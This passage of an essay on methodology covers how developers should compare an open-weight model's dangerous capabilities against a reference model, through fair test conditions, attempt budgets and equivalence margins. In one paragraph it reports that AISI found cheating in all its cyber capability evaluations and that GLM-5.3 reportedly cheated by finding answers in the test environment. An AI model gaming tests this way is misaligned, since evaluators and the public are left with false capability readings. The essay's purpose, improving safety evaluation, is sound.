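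This is one person's audit, so the exact figures deserve less weight than a government laboratory's. Its most useful result for choosing a reference may be that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 85.0%, within four points of Kimi K3. A test on which a two-year-old model comes that close is probably too easy to separate models that differ greatly in practical ability. In OpenAI's gpt-oss study, the clearest lead over other open-weight models came on laboratory troubleshooting, which also suggests that practical tasks separate models better. A reference for biology needs to match the new model on the practical steps that stop amateurs, as well as on facts.

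### What counts as equal treatment

Once a developer has chosen the right domain, it has to test both models under conditions that don't favour either. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is a good example. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so Z.ai's filters couldn't affect the results. It gave every model in its agent tests the same budget for each task and the same basic agent software, which lets a model use tools and work in steps. It published a standard error with nearly every score, and it reproduced two of Z.ai's results to check that it had set up GLM-5.2 correctly.

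*CyberDualEval* (2026) ran Claude models in Anthropic's agent software, GPT models in OpenAI's, and open-weight models in a third program. GLM-5.3 ran at its maximum reasoning setting and the GPT models at medium. Each model had one attempt at each of 1,290 stages. This setup is reasonable for studying how often products refuse in ordinary use, a main purpose of the test, but it would be a bad way to establish that two models are equally capable, especially since five of the seven closed models refused every request to demonstrate or exploit a vulnerability.

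Identical settings can also make a comparison unfair. On CAISI's mathematics tests, scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had recommended. A developer that used its own preferred prompt to test a rival's model could underestimate that model by as much without noticing. The developer should run both models in a common set-up, then spend equal time looking for the best set-up for each, and report both results. For an open release, equal effort includes fine-tuning. OpenAI fine-tuned only gpt-oss, which made its own model look relatively more dangerous, but a developer that fine-tuned only the rival's model would hide a real increase in risk.

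The number of attempts and the computing allowance also have to match. Suppose two identical models each have an independent 20% chance of success on every attempt. If the new model gets one attempt and the reference gets five, the new model has a 20% chance of succeeding, while the reference has a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance of succeeding at least once. The two models would appear to be 47 points apart.

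Testers also need to check how a model got its answers. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 cheated in Irregular's tests. Finding the answer in the test environment doesn't show that a model can break into a system. If a developer removes such successes from its own model's score but copies the rival's score from a press release, the rival will look too capable and the developer's own release will look too safe.

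### Llama 4 and the model people could download

A copied score may also belong to a different version of the model than the one released. When Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. That score put Maverick second on the leaderboard, but it belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the version people could download. LMArena, which said Meta should have made this clearer, added the downloadable version to the site, where it ranked around 32nd.

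Meta's announcement mentioned the experimental version, so a careful reader could have spotted the difference. Although the episode concerned how pleasant a chatbot was to talk to rather than weapons, a developer that had used the 1417 score to choose a reference model would have been citing a result from a model no attacker could download.

Even a test of the right version may not confirm the developer's description of it. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software test that CAISI wrote. Z.ai's figures came from standard benchmarks, whose questions may have been in the training data. If developers overstate a reference model's ability, later releases will seem to add less than they do. The safest remedy is to test the reference model on new questions that its developer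 is unlikely to have seen.

### "No significant difference" is weak evidence

Even if a developer does all this and finds no statistically significant difference between its model and the reference, the two may not be equivalent, because a small test can miss a very large difference.

The network results for Kimi K3 show how large a gap between two models can be without being statistically significant in a small test. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and one of the best closed models did so in six of ten. If the two were equally reliable, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples). Researchers usually call a difference significant only if that figure is below 5%. The gap therefore isn't significant on this measure alone, but this doesn't show that the models are equally dangerous.

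To show equivalence, a developer has to state in advance the largest increase it would tolerate, called the equivalence margin, and then show that the real increase is probably smaller. Suppose the developer sets the margin at five percentage points and runs one of the following tests, in which each model attempts every task once.

| Tasks | Reference solves | New model solves | Increase | 95% range | Below five points? |
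|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 (30%) | 16 (40%) | 10 points | −11 to +31 | Not shown |
| 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 320 (32%) | 2 points | −2 to +6 | Not shown |
| 5,000 | 1,500 (30%) | 1,600 (32%) | 2 points | 0.2 to 3.8 | Yes |

A release decision depends on whether the two models are equivalent, not on whether the difference between them is statistically significant. With 40 tasks, the difference isn't significant, but the new model could be 31 points better. With 5,000 tasks, the difference is significant because the range of plausible differences excludes zero, but the developer can still claim equivalence because the whole range is below five points.

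Few dangerous-capability tests have thousands of tasks; ExploitBench, for example, has 41. The ranges in the table treat the two models' results as independent, so a developer can narrow them by comparing the models task by task, which removes much of the variation caused by some tasks being harder than others. The developer can also repeat each task many times to better estimate how reliably a model solves those 41 tasks, but this doesn't show how the model would do on tasks outside the test. If the range is still too wide, the developer should say that it doesn't know whether the models are equivalent.

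The EU Code allows a "negligible" margin of error on benchmarks but gives no number, so the developer has to choose one. A five-point gain spread over the early stages of ExploitBench might make little practical difference, but a rise from zero to two full takeovers out of 41, also about five points, gives an attacker a new capability. The developer should therefore set a separate margin for the outcome that matters most in each threat scenario. Tse and colleagues argue that capability triggers should be more conservative for open-weight models because the developer can't add controls later, and the same reasoning supports a narrow margin. The developer also has to fix the margin before testing, because a developer that has already seen a four-point increase can easily persuade itself that five points is negligible.

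### Who pays for the tests

Developers could object that these tests are too expensive, since there are many rivals, each has several versions, and biology tests require specialists. This objection is strongest for small companies and for uplift trials with human participants, and much weaker for automated tests. At the prices AISI used in its July lag study, ten full-length attacks on the simulated network with GLM-5.2 would cost about $460, far less than training a large model. Staff time costs more, but the developer has to build most of the set-up anyway to test its own model.

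Some developers already run rivals' models through their own safety tests. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which introduces a family of open-source models, tests Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the same 88 chat-safety tasks as its own models, with 16,458 scored answers for each model. It also tests them on 311 tasks in which the model acts as an agent. These tests cover safe behaviour more than maximum ability, so they don't establish that the models are equally capable of harm, but they show that testing competitors' models on a large scale is practical.

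A developer can also limit thorough testing to the two or three strongest downloadable models in each dangerous domain, using quick tests to identify them. Government evaluations can help with this shortlist. Besides the British and American agencies, Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October, and found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

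A developer that uses a government score as its reference has to test its own model in the same way. For a public test such as ExploitBench, it can follow the published settings and check that it gets roughly the agency's score for the reference model before testing the new one. It can't do this with private tests such as CAISI's biology questions, so the agency would have to test the new model before release. That would also stop the developer from choosing settings that favor its model.

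Shared results would be most useful in biology, where companies can block outside testers. OpenAI revoked Agarwal's access key for "prohibitive biological use" after the audit sent hazardous-biology questions through it. A company has good reason to block such questions from a stranger, but this also stops honest testers from checking a claim that two models are comparable. Government agencies can arrange access that independent auditors can't.
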